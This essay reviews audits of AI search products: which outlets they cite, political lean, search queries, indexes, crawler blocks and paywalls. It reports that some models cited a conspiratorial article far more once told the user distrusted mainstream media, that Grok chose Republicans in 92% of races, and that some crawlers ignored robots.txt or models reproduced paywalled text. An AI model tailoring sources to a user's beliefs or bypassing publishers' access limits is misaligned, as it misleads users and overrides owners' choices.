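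Citing reliable outlets also doesn't require so short a list. Perplexity's top 20 outlets received less than half the share of citations that OpenAI's did, yet 89.7% of its rated news citations went to high-quality outlets, compared with 96.2% for OpenAI. If the two companies' models are a fair guide, citing a much wider range of outlets lowers the high-quality share by about six or seven percentage points. If reliability alone determined the choice, the companies' most-cited outlets should overlap far more than they do. Hundreds of outlets pass the same quality threshold as Reuters, so something else must determine which of them a model cites most.

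Readers can miss local stories when that choice is narrow. A national news agency may report the Ohio governor's race accurately and never mention the school levy that a local paper covered. If several answers rely on the same agency report, they will share any error or omission in it, and a reader who compares the answers won't notice. Citing better-known outlets doesn't guarantee fresh news either. In *Studie zu KI-Quellenauswahl*, an article in the German daily taz, Agora's Vivien Benert says many cited sources were not from the same day, although the prompts asked for current news.

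Users voting on the Arena website showed little sign of caring which outlets an answer cited. Yang analysed 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the voter picked a winner. Longer answers tended to win, but neither the quality nor the political lean of the cited outlets had a statistically significant association with the vote.

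## The political lean of cited outlets

In spring 2025, most news outlets that AI models cited had politically mixed audiences, and nearly all the rest leaned left. The table shows how Yang's audit divides each company's news citations by political lean. The audit counts an outlet as left or right only if one party's supporters were at least about twice as likely as the other's to share it on Twitter.

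| | Left | Centre | Right | Left-leaning citations per right-leaning one | Right-leaning citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 48 | about 23 |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 33 | about 43 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 20 | about 235 |

The last two columns are calculated from Yang's shares and citation counts. His paper gives Google's centre share as 75.2% and Perplexity's as 72.8%, but Google's shares would then total 102.3% and Perplexity's 97.6%. The two figures are switched in the table, on the assumption that they were reversed in the paper.

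OpenAI's models had the smallest share of left-leaning citations but the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning citations, at 48. This ratio leaves out centrist citations and becomes very large when right-leaning ones are rare. OpenAI's models linked to a right-leaning outlet about once in every thousand answers. Another 30 such links, spread over more than 22,000 answers, would have cut the ratio to about 21. The companies rank differently by the gap between their left-leaning and right-leaning shares, which was 14 percentage points for OpenAI, 22 for Perplexity and 26 for Google.

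Some of the left-leaning citations are to foreign outlets. *El País*, *Le Monde* and RBC account for 27% of OpenAI's left-leaning citations, and Al Jazeera, *The Hindu* and Sina account for 17% of Google's. Even without these outlets, left-leaning citations would far outnumber right-leaning ones.

Yang calls the pattern a "pronounced liberal bias" and notes that left-leaning and centre outlets together receive over 98% of news citations. That combined figure doesn't by itself show a liberal bias, because most of it comes from centre outlets. Centre and right-leaning outlets together receive between 74% and 86%, depending on the company, and that doesn't show a conservative bias either.

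### Allowing for the question

To correct for differences between the questions, Yang ran a regression on 9,098 answers to English questions that cited at least one news source. It estimates how the left-leaning share of an answer's news citations varies with each factor while holding the others constant. The factors are the company, the user's country, the length of the answer, and the topic, purpose and wording of the question. Yang ran a second regression for the right-leaning share.

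Google's models had a left-leaning share 4.0 points higher than Perplexity's and a right-leaning share 0.9 points lower. OpenAI's left-leaning share was 2.8 points lower than Perplexity's. Its right-leaning share was 0.4 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These estimates change the order of the companies' ratios. The regression's baseline is a Perplexity model answering an American user who wants a recommendation. For that case, it estimates that 18.5% of citations are left-leaning and 2.5% are right-leaning, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. Applying the company differences gives about the same ratio for OpenAI and about 15 to 1 for Google. These are reference points rather than averages, because the baseline also sets variables such as the number of citations to zero. The regression also weights every answer equally, while the raw shares weight every link equally. Still,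 OpenAI's extreme ratio in the raw data may have more to do with the questions and the method of counting than with any particular tendency to avoid right-leaning outlets.

Yang's regression doesn't fully support his conclusion that the citation patterns come mainly from the AI systems and not from what users ask. He bases this conclusion partly on the finding that none of the topics he identified had a significant association with the left-leaning share. But the regression's variables together explain only 12% of the variation in that share, and several numerical measures of the question's wording are strongly associated with it. The share also varied with the user's country. It was 10 points higher for English questions from Russia than for those from the United States, a larger gap than between any two companies.

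### Google and Bing lean left too

In the summer of 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared AI products with ordinary search on the same questions, which gives a better idea of what AI adds. They tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5 Instant), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search against the first page of results from Google and Bing. They scored the websites on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, which runs from −10 on the left to +10 on the right.

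All eight services had mean and median scores below zero, so the AI products and ordinary search engines both leaned left. For every service except Grok, the mean was lower than the median, which suggests that a minority of strongly left-leaning websites pulled the mean down. Of the domains Gemini cited, 6.4% scored below −5. The differences between services were statistically significant, but with so many citations even trivial differences would be.

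The AI products and the ordinary search engines had this similar lean even though they drew on different websites. Of the domains, 38% appeared in both kinds of search and 37% appeared only in the AI products. ChatGPT favoured the news agencies, while Google and Bing gave more prominence to CNN, *USA Today* and Townhall, a conservative opinion site.

The researchers also averaged the scores of the websites cited in each answer. Only 16% of Grok's answers averaged exactly zero, the lowest share for any AI product, and the researchers contrast this with public claims that Grok is balanced. This is a poor test of balance because it treats an average of −0.2 the same as one of −8 and doesn't show which way the unbalanced answers lean. Most of Grok's answers also cited no website, so the result describes only a minority of what its users saw.

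Zhang and colleagues think that Gemini and Grok would be less biased if they cited more websites. In 62% of its answers, Gemini cited just one website that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. If that website scores −6, the answer scores −6 too, whereas adding three websites that score zero would bring it to −1.5. However, citing more websites would mainly make extreme answers rarer, without changing the overall lean. If a product draws from a pool of websites that averages −1.5, its answers will also average about −1.5, whether each cites one website or ten. Citing four independently chosen websites instead of one would halve an answer's typical distance from that average.

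### Sources for political claims

Neither audit provides much evidence about politics. The largest categories in Zhang and colleagues' queries were arts and entertainment (27%), people and society (19%) and sports (17%). In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate 6,137 political claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models used PolitiFact's scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers ran each search-enabled model twice, once with only the claim and its source, and once with six summaries of PolitiFact articles as well.

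The two Gemini models with search linked to a source in only 14 answers altogether, so the analysis of sources covers GPT-4o Search and GPT-4o mini Search. These gave at least one link in 59% to 72% of their answers, depending on the model and the run. They linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 44% to 59% of answers.

Fact-checking sites were the most common type of source, followed by news outlets and government websites. DeVerna and colleagues looked up each website's NewsGuard reliability rating and the audience score that Yang used. The cited websites tended to have high reliability ratings and lean left. PolitiFact was the most common, with a perfect reliability rating of 100 and an audience score of −0.3, which would fall just inside the centre under Yang's cutoff. The pattern held when the researchers removed PolitiFact, and again when they replaced NewsGuard's ratings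 with the merged list that Yang used.

This is good evidence that the lean extends to political questions, at least for OpenAI's models of early 2025. It isn't fully independent of Yang's audit, though, because he co-wrote this study and both use the same audience scores. Removing PolitiFact still leaves FactCheck.org and Snopes, two other fact-checkers that the models cited often. People checking a politician's claim may well want fact-checkers, but a model might choose different kinds of sources for a general question about an election.

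Search raised GPT-4o's F1 score on the task from 0.26 to 0.76. F1 is a measure of accuracy that here gives each of the six labels equal weight. But the correct answers were PolitiFact's own verdicts, and the model often found the article containing the verdict, so the improvement isn't evidence that left-leaning sources are more accurate in general. DeVerna and colleagues leave the cause of the lean open, suggesting that it could come from the model, the search system, or a correlation between accuracy and political lean among the sources.

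### Biased compared with what?

Calling a set of citations biased implies an idea of what an unbiased set looks like. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), an audit of which parties search engines and AI models mention before elections, acknowledges that for neutral queries "it is not obvious what the expected frequencies should be." The same problem applies to cited outlets. An auditor could compare an AI product's citations with ordinary search results, the audiences of news outlets, all existing outlets, or only the reliable ones, and may reach different conclusions depending on the baseline.

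Earlier studies reviewed by Yang found that Google tends to show more left-leaning sources, whatever the user's politics. AI search tools don't seem to add to this lean. Jaidka and Furniturewala sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections to Google News and to their own AI search tool. The AI tool's results were slightly less left-leaning.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found a difference in the same direction when they compared links in Google's AI Overviews with those in its ordinary results. They ran 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025, across 243 countries. AI Overviews linked to significantly fewer left-leaning sources and significantly more centrist and right-leaning ones. The queries came from collections of real searches on subjects as varied as Covid and shopping, so the finding may not hold for political news. Still, if AI search leans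 left, the available evidence suggests that ordinary search does too, perhaps more strongly. The comparison cannot show whether Google's ordinary results are fair.

**Audiences.** *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) compared the outlets cited by the web-search mode of an AI system in Iceland with what the public reads. The researchers gave each outlet an audience score, using a national survey of which outlets Icelanders used and where they placed themselves politically. They then averaged the scores, weighting each outlet by its number of citations. The average was 0.17 to the right of zero, while the population as a whole was close to zero. Outlets with right-leaning audiences received 57% of the citations that could be matched to the survey.

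So AI systems don't always cite left-leaning outlets, but this result rests on only 153 citations to nine outlets. The system also never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, in its 287 answers. Omitting the biggest outlet, intentionally or not, can considerably change the balance among the rest. Another problem with using audiences as a baseline is that popular outlets may be unreliable, so a product that matched its citations to audience shares might serve readers badly.

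If a product chose outlets at random, its citations would match the political mix of the outlets available. This is easiest to test with a fixed list. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) told three older models to support or refute political statements by drawing on ten outlets (four on the left, three in the centre and three on the right). Random choice would have given the right 30% of the citations, but ChatGPT and Claude mostly named *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN, and rarely named Fox News, the *New York Post* or the *Washington Examiner*. Gemini almost never named any of the ten.

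The models had no search tool, so search indexes and crawler blocks cannot explain which outlets they named. But they also had no articles to choose from. Of the 4,096 pairs of outlet and headline that ChatGPT produced, 3,990 had headlines unlike any the researchers could find. The experiment therefore shows which outlet names the models attach to claims, and a model given real articles may choose differently.

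The supply of sources is much less clear on the open web. Counting outlets gives a one-person website the same weight as a national newspaper, while counting articles gives more weight to outlets that publish more. The relevant supply also changes with the question, because few outlets cover any given story.

### Whether a quality filter could explain the lean

A product that chose sources only for their reliability would still cite more left-leaning outlets if fewer right-leaning ones were reliable. The invented example below has 60 outlets on each side, but more of the high-quality ones lean left.

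| Quality | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | Citations if only quality matters | Citations if lean matters too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 | 400 left, 100 right | 400 left, 40 right |
| Low | 20 | 50 | 20 left, 50 right | 20 left, 20 right |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 420 left, 150 right | 420 left, 60 right |

If the product chose outlets only by quality, citing each high-quality outlet ten times and each low-quality outlet once, left-leaning outlets would still get 2.8 times as many citations as right-leaning ones. If it also avoided right-leaning outlets, the ratio would rise to 7. An auditor who saw only the totals would find a left lean in both cases and could not tell whether the product was avoiding right-leaning outlets.

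Some evidence supports the quality explanation. If it is correct, products that cite more reliable outlets should cite fewer right-leaning ones, and in Yang's raw data they do. OpenAI's models have the highest share of high-quality outlets and the lowest share of right-leaning ones, Google's are in the middle on both, and Perplexity's have the lowest share of high-quality outlets and the highest share of right-leaning ones. Aral and colleagues' results also fit, since AI Overviews linked to more right-leaning sources and more low-credibility sources than ordinary search did.

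However, three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Yang's regression gives a different result. With the questions held constant, Google's models cite fewer high-quality outlets and fewer right-leaning outlets than Perplexity's. One reason may be that Google's models often cite indiatimes.com, which is labelled low-quality and politically centrist in Yang's data.

A filter's effect also depends on how strict it is. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) lists quality scores from an earlier study of 0.88 for CBS News, 0.84 for NBC News and 0.53 for Fox News. A product that required a score of at least 0.5 would accept all three, but one that required 0.6 would exclude Fox News, one of the largest right-leaning outlets in the United States.

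The main objection is that the quality ratings may be biased. Editors and journalists produce most of them, and if they mark right-leaning outlets down partly for their politics, the outlets rated "reliable" will lean left as a result. Agreement between rating services would not rule this out, because the raters may share the same outlook. Defenders can reasonably answer that many criteria, such as whether an outlet corrects its errors, have nothing to do with ideology, but someone still has to decide what counts as an error. It's also unclear whether AI products select for reliability at all. They may favour well-known or widely linked outlets, which often have high ratings.

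The best way to test the quality explanation is to compare outlets of similar quality. In the example, high-quality outlets on both sides get ten citations each if only quality matters, but the right-leaning ones get four each if lean matters too. A real test would also require data on how often each outlet had a relevant article that the product could have cited. The list of retrieved sources would provide some of this data, although the search may already have left out some outlets.

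Neither Yang nor DeVerna and colleagues report such a comparison. DeVerna and colleagues plotted lean against reliability for the websites that the models cited, but the comparison also requires data on the websites that the models could have cited and didn't. It also requires a large sample, and the roughly 23 right-leaning citations from OpenAI's models are far too few to divide into quality bands.

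Disputed ratings would complicate even this test. If raters are too harsh on right-leaning outlets, a right-leaning outlet with a score of 0.8 is better than a left-leaning one with the same score. A product that judged quality accurately would then cite the right-leaning outlet more often, so citing the two equally would hide a preference for the left. Auditors could repeat the comparison with several sets of ratings, including some from panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. A gap that appeared with every set would be hard to attribute to biased raters.

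### The lean of the answer

An answer's text can lean differently from the outlets it cites. A model can summarise a partisan article neutrally, or use a Reuters report to support a one-sided argument. The study of AI browsers had their built-in assistants summarise political articles from 15 outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right, and reports that the summaries reduced political bias. Similarly, a source can mention a party without endorsing it. In the audit of search before elections, parties of the radical right appeared mostly on news websites, which may well have been critical of them.

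In 2026, *The Washington Post* asked six models political questions and had a reporter judge whether the text of each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The model names below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and the percentages from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

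| | Only left-leaning arguments | Both | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer, which suggests the test had about 30 questions. Grok would then have given only two more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. The *Post* also limited answers to 30 words, which left little room to present both sides, although Gemini usually did so.

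The companies' order in the *Post*'s test is almost the reverse of their order in Yang's citation audit. OpenAI's models had the smallest share of left-leaning citations in the audit, but GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sided answers in the *Post*'s test. Google's models had the largest share of left-leaning citations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most balanced answers. More than a year separates the two sets of models and the questions were different, so the comparison doesn't establish that models with more left-leaning citations give more balanced answers. It is still a good reason not to infer the lean of a model's answers from its citations, or the reverse.

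*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on *The New York Times*, which rating services place on the centre-left. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the *Post*'s test, and its owner, Elon Musk, has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots.

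## What agents search for and what the search returns

A search for polls in a Senate race will tend to bring up pollsters, betting markets and election reporters, while a search for how to vote in the same state will mostly bring up its election office. Neither search compares one newspaper with another, but each determines which newspapers the model can cite. If a model runs one search per answer, the chance that it cites outlet *o* is

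$$P(o\text{ cited}) = \sum_q P(q)\;P(o\text{ returned} \mid q)\;P(o\text{ cited} \mid o\text{ returned}, q)$$

The search index determines how often a given query returns an outlet, while the model largely determines how often it writes that query and how often it cites the outlet when it appears in the results.

What a model searches for can affect how often it cites an outlet. In an invented example, an outlet appears in 50% of searches for polls and 10% of searches for candidates' positions, and models cite it half the time it appears. A model that searches for polls in 30% of its answers and for positions in the rest will cite the outlet in 11% of its answers. A model that searches only for positions will cite it in 5%, although both cite it equally often when it appears. Training could strengthen this effect by rewarding a model for restricting its searches to chosen websites.

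### Five models and 35 Senate races

Miyazaki and Thompson recorded both the searches and the citations of five AI models during the 2026 midterm campaign, and published the results in the newsletter *Free Systems*. Every day from 17 October to 3 November, they asked each model the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They collected more than 15,750 answers, probably by asking each question about five times a day, since asking once a day would have produced only 3,150.

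They kept the question open-ended so that each model had to decide what a voter needed to know. The models decided differently.

| | What it searched for | Most-used news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Mainly the candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | Associated Press |
| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, positions in 6% | Yahoo |
| Gemini | Mainly the candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | PBS |
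| Grok | Candidates, issues and how to vote | *The New York Times* |

About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' campaign sites. Over half of Claude's citations went to news sources. Claude also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a campaign or government site. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, more often than any site that averages polls.

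The searches explain some of this. A search for a candidate's positions is likely to return the candidate's own website, which GPT often cited. Claude seldom searched for positions. But searches for polls can't explain most of Claude's news links, because Claude didn't search for polls in 70% of its answers.

Company policy may also have played a part. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares what AI companies say about election questions. OpenAI's policy is that its models should defer to state sources on candidates and ballot measures, and the company shows live vote counts from the Associated Press. GPT's links to state election offices could therefore come from its instructions rather than a general habit. Policy is a weaker explanation for its use of the Associated Press, which was already prominent in Yang's data on OpenAI's models from spring 2025, when there were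 no midterms to cover. Prem and Kshirsagar describe the policies but did not test their effect.

Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their cited sources when asked the same question on the same day. Overlap this low can occur even when both models receive identical search results. Suppose two models receive the same 30 pages, and one cites seven at random while the other cites three. On average, they will share 0.7 of the 9.3 distinct pages cited, or about 7.5%. Equally low overlap among the pages the models retrieved would be stronger evidence that their searches differed.

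A useful baseline would be the overlap between two answers from the same model to the same question on the same day. If two GPT answers shared only 15% of their sources, an overlap of under 10% between GPT and Claude would be unremarkable.

### What one question cannot show

The Senate figures draw on enough answers to be precise for one question, but they don't cover other questions. Claude's tendency to cite news might disappear if a voter asked how to register. States United's *AI and Elections*, an audit by an American democracy group, found that Wikipedia made up 12.3% of the 3,481 links that AI platforms cited, but dominated the sources for questions about candidates. The same platforms would have cited Wikipedia at a different rate if the mix of questions had been different.

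The user's wording also matters, and Miyazaki and Thompson kept it constant. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied people's searches on Google, ChatGPT, an AI version of Bing and their own systems. They found that slanted search terms, combined with tools built to return the most relevant results, can reinforce what people already believe. Changing the search tool reduced this effect more than trying to change the users did. An agent that rewrites the user's question could broaden it or keep its slant. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT names a wider range of news sources when users ask for more diversity.

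Grok's sources were very different when the question was more pointed. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which Convovo, a research and design studio, told GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name one candidate to vote for, without hedging, in nearly 500 congressional and gubernatorial races. GPT searched more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also searched more often for the Democratic candidate, sometimes overlooking the Republican, while Grok was more likely to look up both.

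A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT often used Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. In the Senate study, by contrast, Grok's most-used news outlet was *The New York Times*. The two findings about Grok are compatible because voter guides are not news outlets, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of Grok's sources.

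The Convovo test makes it plausible that the models' political leanings affect their sources through the choice of search terms, but doesn't establish it, because Grok might have picked the conservative guides from the same results that GPT received. Grok looked up both candidates but still chose the Republican in 92% of its answers. Few ordinary users will have seen such answers, because Convovo used the programming interface and a question that the consumer versions of both chatbots initially declined to answer.

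### Questions in other languages

Changing only the language of a question tests the effect of wording more cleanly, because the event stays the same. Before Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai asked Microsoft's Copilot about it in English, German, Swedish, and traditional and simplified Chinese. Copilot relied disproportionately on British and American outlets, such as *The Economist* and the BBC, even when the question was in another language and came from outside the English-speaking world (summarised in Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News*, 2025).

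None of Sweden's major commercial news outlets appeared in Copilot's Swedish answers, although they had covered the election and the researchers used a Swedish internet address. Copilot often cited Swedish Wikipedia, foreign think tanks and American policy organisations instead. The researchers attribute the absence to the publishers' crawler blocks, which would mean that the outlets were missing from the index, not that Copilot ranked them below other sources.

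Blocks don't explain why English sources dominated in every language. Copilot may have translated the questions into English before searching, or Bing may have ranked English pages higher for queries in other languages. The answers and links would look the same either way, so only the search terms could show which happened. Almost 40% of Copilot's citations of professional news were misattributed, factually wrong or both.

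Copilot has changed a lot since 2024, but newer systems show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Suzgun and Zou wrote 2,100 questions from each day's reports on six regional BBC services, five of which publish in languages other than English. Nine of the ten domains the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

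Using English sources also made the answers worse. The chatbots answered 79.3% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other regions. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian, which BBC Hindi had put at 7%. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Across all regions, 38.8% of the 1,497 wrong answers came from failing to find relevant pages and 32.7% from relying on a related page with different facts. The chatbots nearly always answered correctly once they had the right source.

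Suzgun and Zou therefore blame retrieval more than the models' grasp of Hindi. Their evidence for this is good, but retrieval includes the queries as well as the index. They sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. Because each regional service supplied its own stories, the Hindi questions also differed from the others in subject as well as language.

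### One model with two indexes

An auditor can measure the index's effect by keeping the model and replacing the search provider. Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025) did this in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, as a small check on a much larger audit. In the main audit, they compared Google News with their own search tool, which combined GPT-4o with the NewsAPI feed. The two services returned 592,008 articles.

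Their questions followed a template that asked about a party's policies and achievements on an issue, such as air quality, before the 2024 election. GPT-4o, instructed to keep its queries general, wrote five alternatives to each question, and the tool sent these and the original to NewsAPI. GPT-4o then wrote an imaginary answer with placeholders for names and places. The tool ranked the articles by how closely their titles, descriptions and opening text resembled this answer, and GPT-4o wrote its real answer from the top ten.

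Any bias GPT-4o has for or against an outlet therefore had little direct influence on which articles ranked highest. The model mainly wrote the queries and the imaginary answer, so the lean of the results mostly reflects their wording and the articles available through NewsAPI.

The tool's results leaned slightly less to the left than those from Google News and were less relevant. Both services returned mostly left-leaning outlets on almost every issue, whether the query named the Democrats or the Republicans. The main audit can't show why the services differed, because Google News uses a different index and doesn't involve GPT-4o.

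In a smaller but more informative check, Jaidka and Furniturewala ran about 80 American queries through the same tool with Bing in place of NewsAPI, and also typed them into the ChatGPT website.

| | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles | No lean label | Credible articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NewsAPI | 72% | 22% | 6% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with Bing | 35% | 57% | 8% | 82% |
| ChatGPT website | 55% | 6% | 39% | 87% |

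Replacing the index while keeping the same model and query-writing method turned a large left-leaning majority of results into a right-leaning one. This is the clearest evidence here that an index can determine the political lean of what a model reads.

The size of the shift is less certain because there were so few queries. The figures also have no centre category, so an outlet just to the right of centre may count the same as one on the far right. That could be one reason Zhang and colleagues found that Bing's ordinary results leaned slightly left. The gap between the two indexes is more reliable than the figure for either, since the researchers measured both the same way.

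Jaidka and Furniturewala also took the check as support for using NewsAPI to approximate ChatGPT's own search, but the support is weak. Because 39% of the website's articles have no lean label, the true right-leaning share could be anywhere between 6% and 45%.

A second comparison with Google News suggests that the model also matters. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 24 global topics. All three surfaced fewer outlets than Google News and distributed attention among them less evenly. Compared with Google News, GPT-4o-mini gave more emphasis to right-leaning sources, Claude gave them slightly more, and Gemini leaned modestly left. These patterns held when the researchers varied the wording of the prompts. Google News is a demanding baseline for variety because it exists to display many outlets side by side.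 The models tested are also now well out of date.

### Six models with the same search results

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) did the opposite of the Bing check by keeping the search results fixed while changing the model. Hagar asked three OpenAI models and three Claude models five questions about the 2026 midterms. For each question, every model received the same ten articles, whatever it searched for. AllSides rated the publishers of three as left-leaning, three as centrist and three as right-leaning, and the tenth article promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The models could open every article, so queries, rankings and paywalls could not affect which articles the models chose.

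All six models' citations still leaned left. Hagar subtracted the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones among the first three citations, then divided by the number cited. The average ranged from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With three citations per answer, −0.10 means about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article in every three answers, and −0.36 means about one more in every answer.

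The model's choice therefore adds to the lean in this setting, though not necessarily because of the outlets' names or politics. Hagar took most of the articles from those that real AI systems had cited. For three of the five questions, these included too few right-leaning articles, so he found five more himself, which made up a third of the right-leaning articles in the test. Those five may have answered the questions less well.

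The models also differed in how many of the ten articles they cited. The Claude models cited 6.4 to 7.3 on average, and the OpenAI models 2.6 to 3.1. Without any information about the user, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 24% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 26%. The OpenAI models never cited one. Citing more articles explains only part of this gap, because a model that picked three of the ten at random would include the false or conspiratorial one in 30% of its answers.

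Hagar then added one sentence about the user, like those that chatbots store from earlier conversations. Saying that the user liked to read a certain publisher put that publisher among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. For a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate rose from 24% to 78%. Saying that the user was a Republican moved the citations to the right by 0.125, equivalent to replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The shift for a Democrat was too small to distinguish from chance, and the user's occupation made no significant difference.

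Another sentence said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. It shifted citations to the right about as much as saying the user was a Republican did, and with it Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54% of its answers. Most audits miss such effects because they use new accounts or turn memory off. The effects could be larger in a real product, where a stored sentence can also change what the model searches for. Hagar's study used fixed search results, which prevented this.

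## Crawler blocks and paywalls

The six models in Hagar's study could open every article in the search results he gave them. On the open web, many publishers block AI companies' software, so a model may be unable to read an outlet it would otherwise cite.

Publishers usually restrict crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) with robots.txt, a text file that tells them which parts of a site they may visit. A publisher can set one rule for every crawler or name particular ones. AI companies run different crawlers for different jobs, so the effect on citations depends on which ones the publisher names.

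| Name in robots.txt | What it does | Likely effect of a block on citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot, ClaudeBot | Collect text for training | None at first, because the product can still search for the pages and open them |
| OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot | Supply AI search engines | The pages drop out of that company's index, but may remain in another provider's |
| ChatGPT-User, Claude-Web | Open pages in response to a user's question | The search may list a page that the model then can't read |
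| Google-Extended | Controls use of a site's pages in Google's Gemini | The site can disappear from Gemini but stay in AI Overviews |

A newspaper can therefore refuse to let OpenAI train on its articles and still appear in ChatGPT search.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite two studies in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta complied. In June 2024, however, the press reported that Perplexity's crawler ignored robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found 26 reputable news sites that had let this crawler read some of their pages and then barred it completely the following month.

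Publishers can also block crawlers at the network level. The site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, refuses to send pages to any program that identifies itself as an AI crawler. A crawler that gives a false name can get past this unless the server recognises it another way, such as by its network address.

### Paywalls and free copies

Paywalls seem to do little to keep a story out of AI answers. In *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), researchers at McGill University asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026, with web search switched on. The models covered the content of paywalled articles in 64% of cases and of free articles in 70%. With so few articles, the six-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers coded the responses with help from AI tools, mainly Claude, one of the models tested.

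In most cases, the models found the same story free on another site. In the Local News Initiative's *Researchers document AI firms' pilfering of news sites* (2026), Bridgman compared some systems to a person who reaches a paywall, declines to pay and looks for a free version. Sometimes a model cited the paywalled page and reproduced long passages word for word. It may have had access because some sites send the full text to every visitor and only hide it on the screen.

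When a model cites a free rewrite, or a syndicated copy on a portal such as Yahoo, the story is credited to the wrong newsroom in a count of cited domains. A local paper's exclusive investigation is more likely to be missing from the model's answers altogether, because there may be no copy elsewhere.

### The BBC in four AI products

*AI's got news for you* (January 2026), a study by the progressive British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), shows how much one publisher's blocks can matter. For the study, Roa Powell and Carsten Jung put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in October and November 2025, with personalisation turned off.

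*AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. The researchers analysed more than 2,500 links, including only those within the text of an answer and counting repeated links once. News outlets received 40% of the links and government websites 23%. The table combines Tobitt's figures with those in *Revealed* (2026), a press release from the think tank IPPR.

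| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Answers that cite the BBC | 0% | 0% | 36% | 52.5% |
| Most cited news outlet | *The Guardian* | *The Guardian* | BBC | BBC |
| Answers that cite that outlet | 58% | 53% | 36% | 52.5% |
| Its share of links to news outlets | 27% | 37% | 31% | 41% |

Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the 100 queries, so 52.5% means it cited the BBC in 32 answers. Perplexity cited the BBC in 36, slightly more than Google.

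The BBC's own blocks are the best explanation for its absence from ChatGPT. It uses robots.txt to bar AI crawlers, and OpenAI told City AM (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*) that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News not to appear in ChatGPT's responses. Two Google products provide even better evidence. At the time, publishers could withdraw from Gemini without affecting their place in Google's search results, but they couldn't withdraw from AI Overviews without affecting it. The BBC was missing from Gemini but led in AI Overviews. If Google's systems ranked the BBC low, it should have done badly in both.

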